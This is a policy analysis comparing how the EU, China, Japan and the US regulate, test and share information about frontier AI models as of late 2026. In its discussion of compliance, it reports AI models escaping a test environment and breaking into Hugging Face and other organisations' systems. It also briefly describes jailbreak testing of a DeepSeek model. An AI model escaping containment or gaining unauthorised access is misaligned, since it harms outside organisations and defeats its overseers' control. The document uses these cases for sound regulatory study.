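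In the guidelines of 19 December 2025, officials ask organisations to act responsibly by matching their precautions to the risk, involving the people affected, and keeping AI safe, fair and transparent throughout its life. Two ministries also publish more practical guidelines for businesses, with separate advice for those that develop, provide and use AI. In the second Basic Plan, Japan's Cabinet Office promised further guidance on how AI can infringe legal rights. It also wants to expand advice services for people harmed by AI and help companies set up complaint systems.

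Older laws do carry penalties. In October 2024 the Tokyo District Court convicted a man who had used generative AI to write ransomware, under a Penal Code provision on computer viruses that predates such tools. The company in the example would also have to follow data protection law and could be sued for damages if its chatbot defamed someone. Copyright law is more lenient and generally lets developers train on protected works without permission, unless this would unreasonably harm the copyright holder.

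These laws work best when there is a clear offender or victim. The ransomware conviction punished the user but did not require the tools' developers to make the next attempt harder. Existing law also gives officials little reason to examine a model before something goes wrong.

### American state laws and federal contracts

No general US federal law requires an AI developer to register or test its model, though a developer can voluntarily offer the government early access. In September, Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner proposed an AI Safety Board and fines of up to $250,000 per violation per day, according to Mills (2026) in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*. Congress has not passed their bill.

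California's main frontier law, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It does not apply to the model in the example. Had the company used 1.1 × 10^26 operations instead, and if its annual revenue exceeded $500 million, it would have had to:

- publish a framework explaining how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks, and follow it
- publish a report with the new model, including the results of its risk assessments and the role of any outside evaluators
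- send the state regular summaries of the risks from models it uses internally
- report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury

The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Each violation can cost a large developer up to $1 million.

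SB 53 does not require any particular test. A company with a weak framework complies as long as it publishes the framework and follows it. The American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, defends this approach in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), arguing that compulsory transparency is the right place to start when technology changes faster than detailed rules can. Transparency helps outsiders spot a weak framework, but it does not give the state power to require a better one.

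Winshell (2025) reports in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that legislators weakened the law after lobbying by the technology industry. According to his *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (2025), late amendments also narrowed its protection for whistleblowers. The law mainly protects employees whose job involves managing critical safety risks, so an engineer on another team who noticed a danger by chance might not qualify.

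New York's RAISE Act uses the same compute threshold and takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives large developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, while California normally allows 15 days. The maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois has also passed a frontier AI law, according to AEI.

The company still has duties in California, because other state laws apply regardless of compute. One requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data. Another, in effect since August 2026, covers systems with more than a million monthly users. Their providers must embed hidden marks in AI-made images, video and audio, let users add a visible label, and offer a free tool that detects the provider's own output. Each violation carries a penalty of $5,000 per day.

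Federal agencies can impose further conditions as customers. Under the July 2025 order on "woke AI", their contracts for language models must require truthful and politically neutral answers. If an agency cancels a contract because the developer broke these terms and did not fix the problem, the developer pays to remove the system.

### The same release in four places

| | European Union | China | Japan | United States |
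|---|---|---|---|---|
| File | Notice to the Commission; technical documentation; a model report if it signed the code | Security assessment and algorithm filing | Nothing | Nothing federal; nothing under SB 53 |
| Test | Systemic risks, including simulated attacks | Training data, answers and refusals | Nothing compulsory | Nothing compulsory |
| Disclose | Summary of training content to the public; serious incidents to the AI Office | Information about the algorithm and training data to regulators | Whatever officials ask for under Article 16 | Summary of training data in California |
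| Label | Notice to users; machine-readable marks | Visible and hidden labels | Nothing specific to AI | Hidden marks and optional visible labels on media in California |
| Risk of refusing | Fine of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million; withdrawal from the market | No launch; suspension; fines | Official advice and bad publicity | State fines; loss of federal contracts |

The EU and China require the most work from developers, but little of it overlaps. European evaluators would check whether the model could help someone make a pathogen, while Chinese officials would spend much of their time reviewing its answers about history and politics. A company could use the same hidden labels for AI-generated content in both places with some technical changes, but it would need a separate safety assessment for each.

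### What compute thresholds miss

A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations may be as capable as any on the market. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models it had released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had taken less than 10^26 operations to train. That figure covers all stages of training, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong. Vladimir Nesov pointed out there that because Anthropic said only "most", the largest models, such as Claude Mythos, may have exceeded the 10^26 threshold.

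SB 53 probably still covers Anthropic, because training a single model with more than 10^26 operations makes a company a frontier developer. But the duty to publish a safety report at release applies to each model separately, so developers could legally have released many of the year's most capable models in California without a report.

Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, drew the same conclusion. Anthropic called a threshold of 10^26 FLOPs of training compute a starting point when it supported SB 53, and since June 2026 it has recommended 10^25, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most competitors because he believes Anthropic trains its models more efficiently. That makes the proposal more credible, although a large company can afford compliance more easily than a new rival.

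A threshold of 10^25 operations would also become outdated quickly, because developers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with less compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimated the gain at about sixfold a year. At that rate, a developer could match the model in the example a year later with about 8 × 10^24 operations, just below the EU threshold. *The Closing Window* (2026) reports other estimates ranging from threefold to sixtyfold a year. At those rates, the compute needed to match the model would fall below the threshold in about a year and a half at the slowest and under five months at the fastest.

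What counts as training compute is also uncertain. When EU lawmakers drafted the Act, the first stage of training used 90% to 99% of the total, according to the research group Epoch AI. Much of a model's ability now comes from later training, from data that other models generate, and from distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a large one. A company could use 10^26 operations to train a large private model, then use a tenth as many to distil it into a public one. The public model may cross a threshold only if regulators also count the compute used to train the private one.

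As computing power gets cheaper, fixed thresholds also cover more models that are no longer remarkable. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that between 103 and 306 models would exceed 10^25 operations by the end of 2028. Epoch AI has warned that regulators must either cope with a large number of models or raise the threshold over time. Raising it would exclude unremarkable models but miss even more of the efficient ones.

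Compute is still useful as an early trigger despite these faults, because a regulator can check a developer's figure against purchases of chips and electricity. Capability tests are more relevant, but they need a finished or nearly finished model. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommended updating the thresholds and combining them with other measures. The EU can do both, because the Commission may change the figure and may designate a smaller model based on its capabilities or number of users. California's technology department can recommend a new definition each year, but the legislature has to enact it. The EU's threshold is the better filter for the example because it is lower and officials can designate models that fall below it.

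### Whether companies comply

The EU's experience shows that developers may not follow even binding rules when nobody can enforce them. Developers of new models had to publish summaries of their training content from August 2025. When the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information a year later, some went to companies that had not done so, according to *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026), from the Spanish blog TIC's en la Web. More than 30 companies received requests. Those with systemic-risk models had to answer extra questions about safety, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, whose firm represents AI developers in the EU. He describes supervision before August 2026 as "very cooperative". By early December, the requests had not led to a publicly announced fine.

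Two incidents in the summer of 2026 tested the safety duties. OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Brando Benifei, who had steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company blog post, according to Yicai. According to a Euronews article summarised in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), both developers then volunteered documents, but the AI Office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests.

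Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers the incidents. Its duties apply to models on the EU market, and the OpenAI models were in a test environment when they escaped. The best argument that the Act covers the incidents is that the code of practice calls for developers to manage risks throughout a model's life. That argument is weaker if the model never goes on sale in Europe.

SB 53 did not cover the Hugging Face break-in either. California officials said the break-in fell below the law's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). McCandlish blames the compute threshold, but lowering it might not have brought the break-in under the law. Most of the incidents that SB 53 requires companies to report involve death, injury or catastrophic harm, and a break-in at a software platform may cause none of these. A better law would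 also require companies to report near misses, so that regulators could act before anyone is hurt.

Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked the state to strengthen it the following month. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, had meanwhile opened an investigation. In September he served OpenAI with a subpoena, according to his office's announcement, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). The state could therefore still act despite the gap in SB 53, but officials had to investigate after the fact instead of receiving a report automatically.

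Voluntary disclosure has been uneven too. California's legislators wrote in SB 53 that major developers already published safety frameworks, but that "not all developers are providing reporting that is consistent and sufficient". *OmniCompliance-100K* (2026), a dataset of legal rules, reproduces the passage. Companies that disclose little can save money and avoid embarrassment while benefiting from the reputation of those that disclose more.

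Companies in China have completed the filing for hundreds of services, but a registered chatbot may no longer meet the standard after many updates from its developer, and outsiders cannot easily check whether it does.

### Does soft law work in Japan?

Defenders of Japan's approach argue that penalties are unnecessary because Japanese companies follow official guidance anyway. Companies do have good reasons to follow it. A bank or telephone company deals with the same ministry for decades and needs its goodwill for licences and other decisions. Companies often help write the guidelines, so they understand them and consider them workable. Ignoring official advice can also damage a company's reputation with customers and business partners.

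This cooperation is more impressive, at least formally, because Japan's Administrative Procedure Act makes compliance with official guidance voluntary and forbids officials from punishing those who decline. If companies comply anyway, it must be either largely because of informal pressure or because the guidance contains little that they would not have done by themselves. It is hard to tell which, because companies do not have to report whether they follow the AI guidelines.

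The argument is weakest for frontier models, whose developers are mostly American, need few Japanese licences and have no long relationship with a ministry in Tokyo. The refusals to cooperate with Article 16 inquiries show that official requests are not always enough. They do not prove that foreign companies are less cooperative, because the government did not name the companies.

Japan's dealings with X over Grok, the chatbot that made sexualised images of real people, are a more favourable case. In January 2026 the Cabinet Office asked X to improve its safeguards, and X restricted the feature that month. But other governments were also pressing the company. The European Commission opened a formal investigation into X under a different law, the Digital Services Act (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026), which carries large fines.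 Japan may have benefited from penalties that other governments could impose.

Soft law therefore seems adequate for a Japanese insurer deciding how to supervise its chatbot, because the insurer already answers to a regulator with real powers. It is much less dependable for the company in the example, which could ignore the Cabinet Office and keep selling its model in Japan.

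## Government testing of the most capable models

All four governments have bodies that can test AI models themselves, so they don't have to rely solely on what companies choose to tell them. The EU and China can force a developer to take part, although China's compulsory test mostly concerns how a chatbot handles sensitive subjects. American and Japanese testers need the developer's consent.

To test hacking ability, evaluators usually give the model a target in an isolated copy of a computer network and record how far it gets. To test whether the model could help someone make biological weapons, they may ask it questions that only specialists can answer and compare its answers with experts' answers. They also try to trick the model into ignoring its safeguards.

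How much government evaluators learn depends on their access. Anyone with an account can test a finished chatbot, but only the developer of a closed model can supply a version without the training to refuse dangerous requests. Evaluators want that version because a model that refuses to write an attack may still be capable of it, and someone will probably find a way around the refusal. Early access also matters because, if a test shows that a model can break into common hospital software, the software's makers have a chance to fix it before the model is released.

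### Six questions about each body

The table describes the position in early December 2026. It lists the United States and China twice because each has two separate arrangements.

| Body | Can it compel access? | Before or after release? | Which risks? | Staff or budget | Does it publish? | What follows a bad result? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI (US) | No | Both | Cyber, biological and chemical; foreign models' security and political slant | $10 million a year; acting director | Not since summer 2026 | Nothing automatic |
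| NSA-led process (US) | No | Before | Cyber | Not public | No; the benchmark is classified | Developer may share the model early |
| AI Safety Institute (Japan) | No | Mostly after | General safety; now also cyber and national security | A few dozen people; increase planned | Guides and tools | Ministries are to receive the results |
| AI Office (EU) | Yes, since August 2026 | Mostly after | Systemic risks | More than 125 in 2025, for all its work | No general duty to publish results | Orders to reduce risk, withdrawal, fines |
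| Cyberspace Administration (China) | Yes, for public services | Before | Mostly content | Not public | Lists of approved services | No launch |
| Research institutes (China) | No | Mostly after | Cyber, biological, loss of control and others | Spread over many institutions | Some results | Nothing automatic |

None of these bodies can both compel access to models and routinely test them for dangerous capabilities before release. The American arrangements come closest on timing and expertise, and the European arrangement comes closest on legal power.

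### From safety institute to CAISI

The US Commerce Department created the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 at President Biden's direction, as Mitchell recounts in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026). It was part of NIST, the federal standards agency. Biden's executive order required developers of the largest models to report their safety test results to the government, but the institute could not require developers to provide their models. In August 2024 it signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major new models before and after release. Later that year the institute and its British counterpart jointly tested one model from each company and published the results.

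Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, which ended the reporting duty but left the voluntary agreements in place. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* called it "pro-innovation" and "pro-science". Lutnick complained that officials had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. Although the new name dropped the word "safety", the centre kept its work on cyber, biological and chemical risks.

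In September 2025, CAISI evaluated models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. It did not need DeepSeek's permission, because anyone can download the models. When researchers used a common technique for getting round safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models tested. In *CAISI Letter*, an appeal to the administration, Republican senator Budd (2026) cited this evaluation and argued that more such research would help American developers of models and benchmarks.

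The centre then lost two directors in four months. In April 2026, the month Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, the administration hired Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, to run the centre and removed him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head, according to *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026).

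CAISI nevertheless gained access to more models. On 5 May it announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release, according to AI Law Wiki's *News CAISI Google Microsoft xAI May 2026* (2026). With OpenAI and Anthropic, that made five companies, including all the leading American developers of closed models.

### The order of 2 June 2026

The White House was also considering one order to create an AI working group and another to stop companies from interfering with the government's use of AI. Later in May it withdrew a draft order on frontier models. Drafts would have given the government access to a model up to 90 days early, but the order Trump signed on 2 June reduced this to 30. A leading company may release several models a year, so a 90-day wait could have used up much of a model's time at the frontier. But the shorter period leaves less time for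 slow tests, such as measuring how much a model helps people with no training in hacking.

The process in the signed order has five steps:

1. Several agencies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), develop a classified benchmark of models' ability to carry out cyber operations and set a threshold on it.
2. A developer that wants to take part asks the government whether a model it is building crosses the threshold.
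3. The NSA's director decides whether it is a "covered frontier model", after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA, the agency that defends civilian networks.
4. If it is, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners".
5. The developer and the government choose those partners together, with the aim of strengthening critical infrastructure.

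The 30 days end when the model is released to trusted partners, so the public may wait longer. During that extra time, a bank or power company could use the model to find weaknesses in its own systems. The White House also ordered the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse where companies and agencies coordinate finding software flaws and distributing fixes. The order expressly rules out using these provisions to require licences for new models.

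The law firm Skadden's briefing *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes continuity between the order and the voluntary commitments that the Biden White House obtained from developers in 2023. The new process is narrower, because a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was poor at hacking would not be "covered". CAISI can still test for biological risks under its own agreements. But the order gives the lead to the Treasury, the NSA and CISA, and gives the Commerce Department, which includes CAISI, only a consulting role.

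The government has good reason to classify the benchmark. A published test would show attackers which tasks it considers most dangerous, and developers could train their models to do well or badly on the test. But outsiders cannot catch mistakes in a classified test. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. It proposes that federally funded research centres with security clearance, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, assess models independently while agencies keep the final decision. Such centres already work for the Defense Department and take no money from the developers, so this would reduce the risk of error without disclosing the test. However, their assessment would add a stage to a process that has only 30 days.

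### What the agencies produced

The order gave the agencies 60 days, until 1 August, to complete the benchmark and the framework for developers. A White House official told Axios that they met the deadline (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. On 3 August an official confirmed that the hacking tests were ready but did not disclose what they measured or how agencies would report the results (Rozen, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*, 2026). Days earlier, OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems.

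The White House briefed companies the next day but did not plan to publish the framework. Most public information about it comes from people at the briefings, who told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that it defines a covered model as a closed one with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not make clear what counts as either. During the review, the model would stay in a high-security environment, with limits on which employees could use it and a log of who did. Officials from several agencies would take part, and companies with less advanced models would probably not be included.

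The framework's most questionable feature is that it excludes open models, whose weights anyone can download. The administration wants American open models to compete with Chinese ones, and a month's delay could discourage developers. But early testing matters more for open models, because nobody can recall the copies or restore safeguards that users have removed. The exclusion could also let a company avoid the process by releasing a dangerous model openly.

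Officials also encouraged companies to share models as close as possible to public release. Testing these models makes the results more relevant to what customers will use, but it leaves little time to fix problems and does not address dangers during development. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face from a test environment before any public release, so a review of nearly finished models would have come too late.

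Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* pointed out that secrecy made it hard for companies outside the briefings to decide whether to join. It also left American allies uncertain, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank that usually opposes regulation, complained that people outside the process could not learn the criteria, the companies involved or the reasoning behind any result. The government can classify the cyber benchmark and still publish the application procedure and the rules for choosing trusted partners.

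In September a second Axios report, also titled *Scoop* (2026), found that there was no public standard for reporting incidents and that it was still unclear who reviews the models. The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner (2026) wrote *The Many Open Questions* for the legal site Lawfare. He asked, among other things, whether a company that joins may also share its model with other governments.

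### CAISI falls silent

In 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that Trump administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports while the government carried out the June order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which relays the report, notes that it relied on unnamed sources. The Associated Press found in November that CAISI had stopped publishing its research (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026). The halt is well established, but the evidence that officials ordered it is weaker. The White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the centre.

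After the government classified its cyber benchmark, officials might simply have needed time to decide which of CAISI's results they could safely release. But in an August letter to Lutnick, Representative Ro Khanna (2026), a Democrat on the House committee on China, asked why CAISI had removed documents about its agreements with companies and had not published findings on political manipulation in Chinese models. The classification would not explain either omission, because neither subject would reveal how to break into a network. Khanna also wrote that the White House had "abruptly ousted" both directors, although other accounts describe Fall's departure as a resignation.

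The White House has meanwhile taken more control of the centre, now officially the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. By October, the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Michael Kratsios, the science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) attributes this plan to a report in The Information, in which a White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department. Two former officials later told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

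Supporters told the Associated Press that being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. Its budget of $10 million a year is about an eighth of the British institute's. Critics feared that political staff could tone down results that embarrassed the industry. Both could be right. The centre now has access to the president, which would help it get its warnings heard, but it does not publish regularly, so those warnings would be easier to suppress.

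Coordination remains a problem. Geller reported in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (2026) that CISA, one of the three agencies the June order put in charge, was not on the White House's new AI task force.

### Japan strengthens its institute

Japan's AI Safety Institute was founded in February 2024 and has mostly published guidance, such as manuals on evaluating AI systems and simulating attacks on them. It works within a public agency for information technology, with staff on loan from ministries and companies. In the second Basic Plan, adopted on 14 July 2026, Japan's Cabinet Office gave it the more ambitious job of "proactive evaluation" of frontier models to help prevent threats to national security. The plan also assigns it to collect reports of AI weaknesses and incidents from other countries and to share information in a crisis.

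The institute needs more people and equipment for this. The Cabinet Office promised to recruit technical experts and prepare computing environments for testing, but it set no staffing target or deadline. Hiring will be difficult because these specialists can earn far more at AI companies.

The plan's most useful idea is to formally link test results to government rules. For example, if the institute found that AI agents could fool banks' identity checks, the Financial Services Agency should receive the results and update its guidelines. CAISI has no equivalent link. However, Japan's ministries would still decide whether to act, and the plan does not commit them to a deadline or to publishing their reasons.

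The institute's main weakness is its limited access to models. It can pay to use a foreign company's public chatbot, but it cannot require the company to provide a version without safeguards or access before launch. The proposed revision of the AI Act could give the institute more information, though it might still have to negotiate for access to the model.

### Europe's power to inspect

The AI Office can evaluate a general-purpose model to investigate a systemic risk, or when the developer's documents are not enough to determine whether the model complies with the AI Act. A panel of independent scientists can prompt an investigation by issuing an alert. The Office may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer about its internal tests and safeguards. It can then demand access to the model through its programming interface or by other technical means, including source code, and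 the Commission can fine a developer that refuses. The Office can also appoint outside experts to carry out the evaluation.

These powers apply to models on the EU market. Before release, the Office relies mainly on test results and reports from developers, so it reviews their tests more than it repeats them. This saves public money and leaves testing to the people who know the model best, but if a developer misses a danger, the Office may miss it too.

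The Office's staff also have to write guidance, support European AI companies and supervise many other systems, so only some of them can evaluate frontier models. In 2025 the Office advertised contracts worth about €9 million for technical help, including tests for risks from weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Contractors can add expertise quickly, but some may also work for the companies whose models they assess, so the Office needs to check for conflicts of interest before relying on their results.

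### China's regulators and research institutes

China requires chatbots to pass a security assessment before launch, which gives its officials more control over releases than any other government in this comparison has. But the assessment is a poor test for the dangers that concern the NSA, because a chatbot could pass the content checks and still be very good at finding software flaws.

In China, research institutes do most of the testing for dangerous capabilities. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, which belongs to the industry ministry, runs safety benchmarks for Chinese models. In 2025 the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory tested Chinese and American models for seven dangers, including cyberattacks, biological weapons and self-replication. No model crossed the researchers' "red lines", but most reached the intermediate "yellow" zone for persuasion and manipulation.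 These results are weak evidence about the much more capable models of late 2026. The institutes cannot stop a release, though ministries may listen to them.

No single Chinese body corresponds to CAISI. The China AI Safety and Development Association, founded in February 2025, represents the country in exchanges with foreign safety institutes. Its members include Tsinghua University, the Shanghai laboratory and the industry ministry's academy. The association gives foreign governments contact with some of China's best researchers, but not with the regulator that approves chatbots.

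### A developer that refuses to share

Suppose an American company finishes a closed model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in hospital software. It does not offer any government early access and plans a worldwide launch in a week.

The June order would not help the US government, because its process begins with the developer's request. Officials could put pressure on the company in other ways. Levi and colleagues expect that companies that stay out may find it harder to win federal contracts or become trusted partners, although the order sets no penalty. Export controls are a stronger tool. The Commerce Department can tell a company by letter that it needs a licence to send certain technology abroad, and according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026), the administration had issued a letter imposing export controls by mid-June. Such a letter might delay the foreign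 part of the launch and persuade the company to negotiate, but it would not entitle CAISI to test the model. Officials would also have to know about the danger in time.

The EU would probably learn of the model from the compulsory notice about training compute. Once the model was on sale in Europe, the AI Office could demand access, order safeguards or remove it from the market. An attacker would still have some days or weeks to use it. If the company did not launch the model in Europe, the Office would have little power over it, and criminals elsewhere could still use the model against European hospitals.

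In Japan, the AI Safety Institute could test the model only after launch and warn hospitals through the existing cybersecurity programme. In China, the company would legally need clearance to offer the model to the public, so regulators could stop the launch. They might approve it anyway, because their main test was not designed to detect hacking ability. A model sold only to businesses might not need that clearance.

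China therefore has the most power to block this release but is unlikely to recognise why it should. American agencies have the expertise but can test the model only if invited. The EU falls between them. If the company released the weights for download, even the EU's power to order a recall would do little.

### Is voluntary access better?

The Trump administration argues in the White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* that the government should "partner with innovators". After the September accord, the vice president also praised the administration's preference for working with companies over regulating them, according to Robles (2026) in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*.

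There is a strong practical case for voluntary testing. Evaluators need a company's engineers to supply special versions of a model, set up its tools and explain odd results. A company that fears punishment may do only what the law requires and send lawyers to meetings, while one that expects help may share a problem early, especially if the NSA can tell it about secret threats in return. The British institute has tested leading models voluntarily before release, and CAISI had agreements with five companies by May. OpenAI asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support.

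These examples show that voluntary access can work with willing companies, but not what a reluctant company would do, because the companies with the most to hide are the least likely to volunteer. European officials already found voluntary disclosure inadequate after the break-ins of summer 2026, when they had to make formal requests to OpenAI and Anthropic.

American companies' cooperation may also be less voluntary than it looks. Conner calls the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system, and companies that decline to take part have reason to worry about contracts and export controls. If they take part because of that pressure, their cooperation partly supports the case for compulsion. Informal pressure is also less fair than a legal duty, because a company cannot appeal against an unwritten threat and officials can pressure one competitor but not another.

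A government could give testers a legal right to examine the few most capable models and still conduct most tests by agreement, as the EU's structured dialogue allows. Companies would still have reasons to cooperate, and a developer that refused could not release its model anyway. The main risk is that a badly run agency could delay useful models, so the law would need a short deadline and a clear threshold. The June order already contains a 30-day limit that Congress could use.

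## Cooperation among allied governments

Governments use the word "cooperation" for at least four different things:

- agreeing on shared principles, such as that developers should test models before release
- accepting one another's rules, so that a safety evaluation done for Brussels also counts in Tokyo
- exchanging test results and reports of incidents
- joint industrial policy, such as financing AI infrastructure together or restricting the same exports

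Japan, the United States and the EU have agreed on many principles and some industrial projects. Their testing bodies compare methods more than results, and the three have not yet accepted one another's AI rules.

NIST's workshop slides *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) distinguish information sharing (a continuing exchange among developers, researchers and governments) from incident reporting (a formal notice to a designated authority). Allied governments share some information, but they have no common authority to which companies must report incidents.

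| Kind of cooperation | Arrangement | Who takes part | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared principles | Hiroshima principles and code of conduct | G7; 66 countries and regions in the Friends Group | Voluntary |
| Shared principles | OECD reporting framework | Companies and other organisations | Voluntary |
| Shared principles | Council of Europe AI convention | Signatories include Japan, the US and the EU | Binding on those that ratify it |
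| Acceptance of each other's rules | None yet; Japan and Singapore are comparing two sets of guidelines | Japan, Singapore and other ASEAN members | Study only |
| Exchange of test results and incident reports | International network of AI safety institutes | Nine countries and the EU | Voluntary |
| Joint industrial policy | ASEAN-Japan AI initiative | Japan and Southeast Asian governments | Voluntary |
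| Joint industrial policy | American AI export programme | US companies and foreign buyers | Commercial contracts |

### The Hiroshima principles and code

In May 2023 Japan hosted the summit of the G7, a group of seven large democracies in which the EU also takes part. The leaders began the Hiroshima AI Process there to discuss the opportunities and risks of generative AI. In October the leaders of the G7 (2023) welcomed voluntary principles and a voluntary code of conduct for organisations that develop the most advanced AI systems.

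The two texts have the same structure. The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Guiding Principles for Organizations Developing Advanced AI System* contains 11 principles, and the G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* expands them into 11 actions. Developers should:

1. find, evaluate and reduce risks throughout a system's life, including before release
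2. watch for weaknesses, incidents and misuse after release
3. publish what their systems can do, where they fail and how people should use them
4. share information and report incidents to companies, governments, civil society and researchers
5. adopt and disclose policies for managing risk
6. protect their models and data against theft
7. help users identify AI-generated content
8. give priority to research on safety and other risks
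9. develop AI for global problems such as climate change and disease
10. support international technical standards
11. protect personal data and intellectual property

The code adds practical detail to the principles. The principles recommend robust security controls, including against threats from a company's own staff, and the code also recommends limiting access to unreleased models and regularly reviewing security measures. For testing, the code lists risks that developers should consider, from biological weapons and hacking to discrimination and models that copy themselves. Japan championed this text in 2023, when it included self-copying models, but three years later Japan's second Basic Plan left loss of control out of its examples of risk.

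The G7 could agree so quickly partly because the code lets each jurisdiction carry out the actions in its own way. The EU could pass a binding law while Japan and the United States relied on companies' promises. But because of this flexibility, following the code does not prove compliance with the EU's AI Act or any other law.

### What companies report

In February 2025 the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, launched a framework for companies to report how they apply the code. The first version had 39 questions in seven sections, on subjects such as risk evaluation, security and the labelling of AI content. The OECD publishes the answers in full but does not check them.

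Organisations filed 25 reports in 2025. Participants included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and many Japanese companies, such as NTT, Fujitsu and SoftBank. The OECD (2026) launched version 2.0 on 28 May alongside a meeting of G7 digital ministers in Paris. The new version has separate questions for companies that develop models, build applications or use AI, is simpler for small businesses, and covers AI agents.

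By 19 November, the OECD had published another 35 reports: ten from France, eight from Japan, seven from the United States and ten from other countries. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft reported again. But fewer than half of the roughly 55 organisations that had pledged in May to use the new version had done so, and Mistral was among those that had not. Meta and xAI have not filed in either year. Chinese developers cannot file, because the framework is open only to organisations from countries with certain ties to the OECD.

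The OECD's *G7 AI transparency reporting*, a summary of the first 20 reports, found that developers of highly capable models had set capability thresholds that trigger extra safeguards. Most organisations told users when they were dealing with AI, but few used technical marks such as watermarks. Companies that sell to consumers tended to publish documents about their models, while those that sell to businesses disclosed more in contracts.

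### Do the reports change anything?

Critics of voluntary frameworks object that companies can sign up, describe what they already do and change nothing. The best evidence comes from *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), which reviewed 24 reports, surveyed 110 people who work on AI and interviewed some of those involved. It found most answers general and hard to verify. Companies described simulated attacks and safety evaluations but rarely gave error rates or test scores, and most did not clearly separate their current practices from their plans.

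Comparing companies was also difficult because their reports ranged from 9 to 60 pages and differed in scope. Thirteen organisations described company-wide practices, ten also covered particular models, and one focused on its models. Some large developers mostly referred readers to their other publications. Anthropic's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), for instance, does this at the start of its answer on how the company classifies risks.

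Some of these faults came from the questions, many of which asked whether a company did something, not how. A company could therefore report that it had a privacy policy without explaining how it removes personal details from training data. *Unmitigated?* (2026), a study of how large companies respond to AI risks, points out that a company could describe its whole risk management process without naming any risk it faced. *Unmitigated?* calls version 2.0 an improvement, but recommends asking companies to link each risk to the measure that addresses it.

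Participants said that writing a Hiroshima report made their legal, technical and executive staff agree on who was responsible for what, and helped them find gaps. This is probably most useful to small companies that have never written down their procedures. The reports are unlikely to have changed much about how OpenAI and Anthropic behave, because both already had safety frameworks and EU and California law now require much of the same disclosure.

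A ranking would put more pressure on companies to improve, but participants strongly opposed one, arguing that a company that admitted a weakness would score worse than one that hid it. This is a fair objection to ranking unverified reports, but it would be much weaker if independent auditors checked them. Bogen and colleagues recommend that companies disclose which parts of their reports an outsider has audited.

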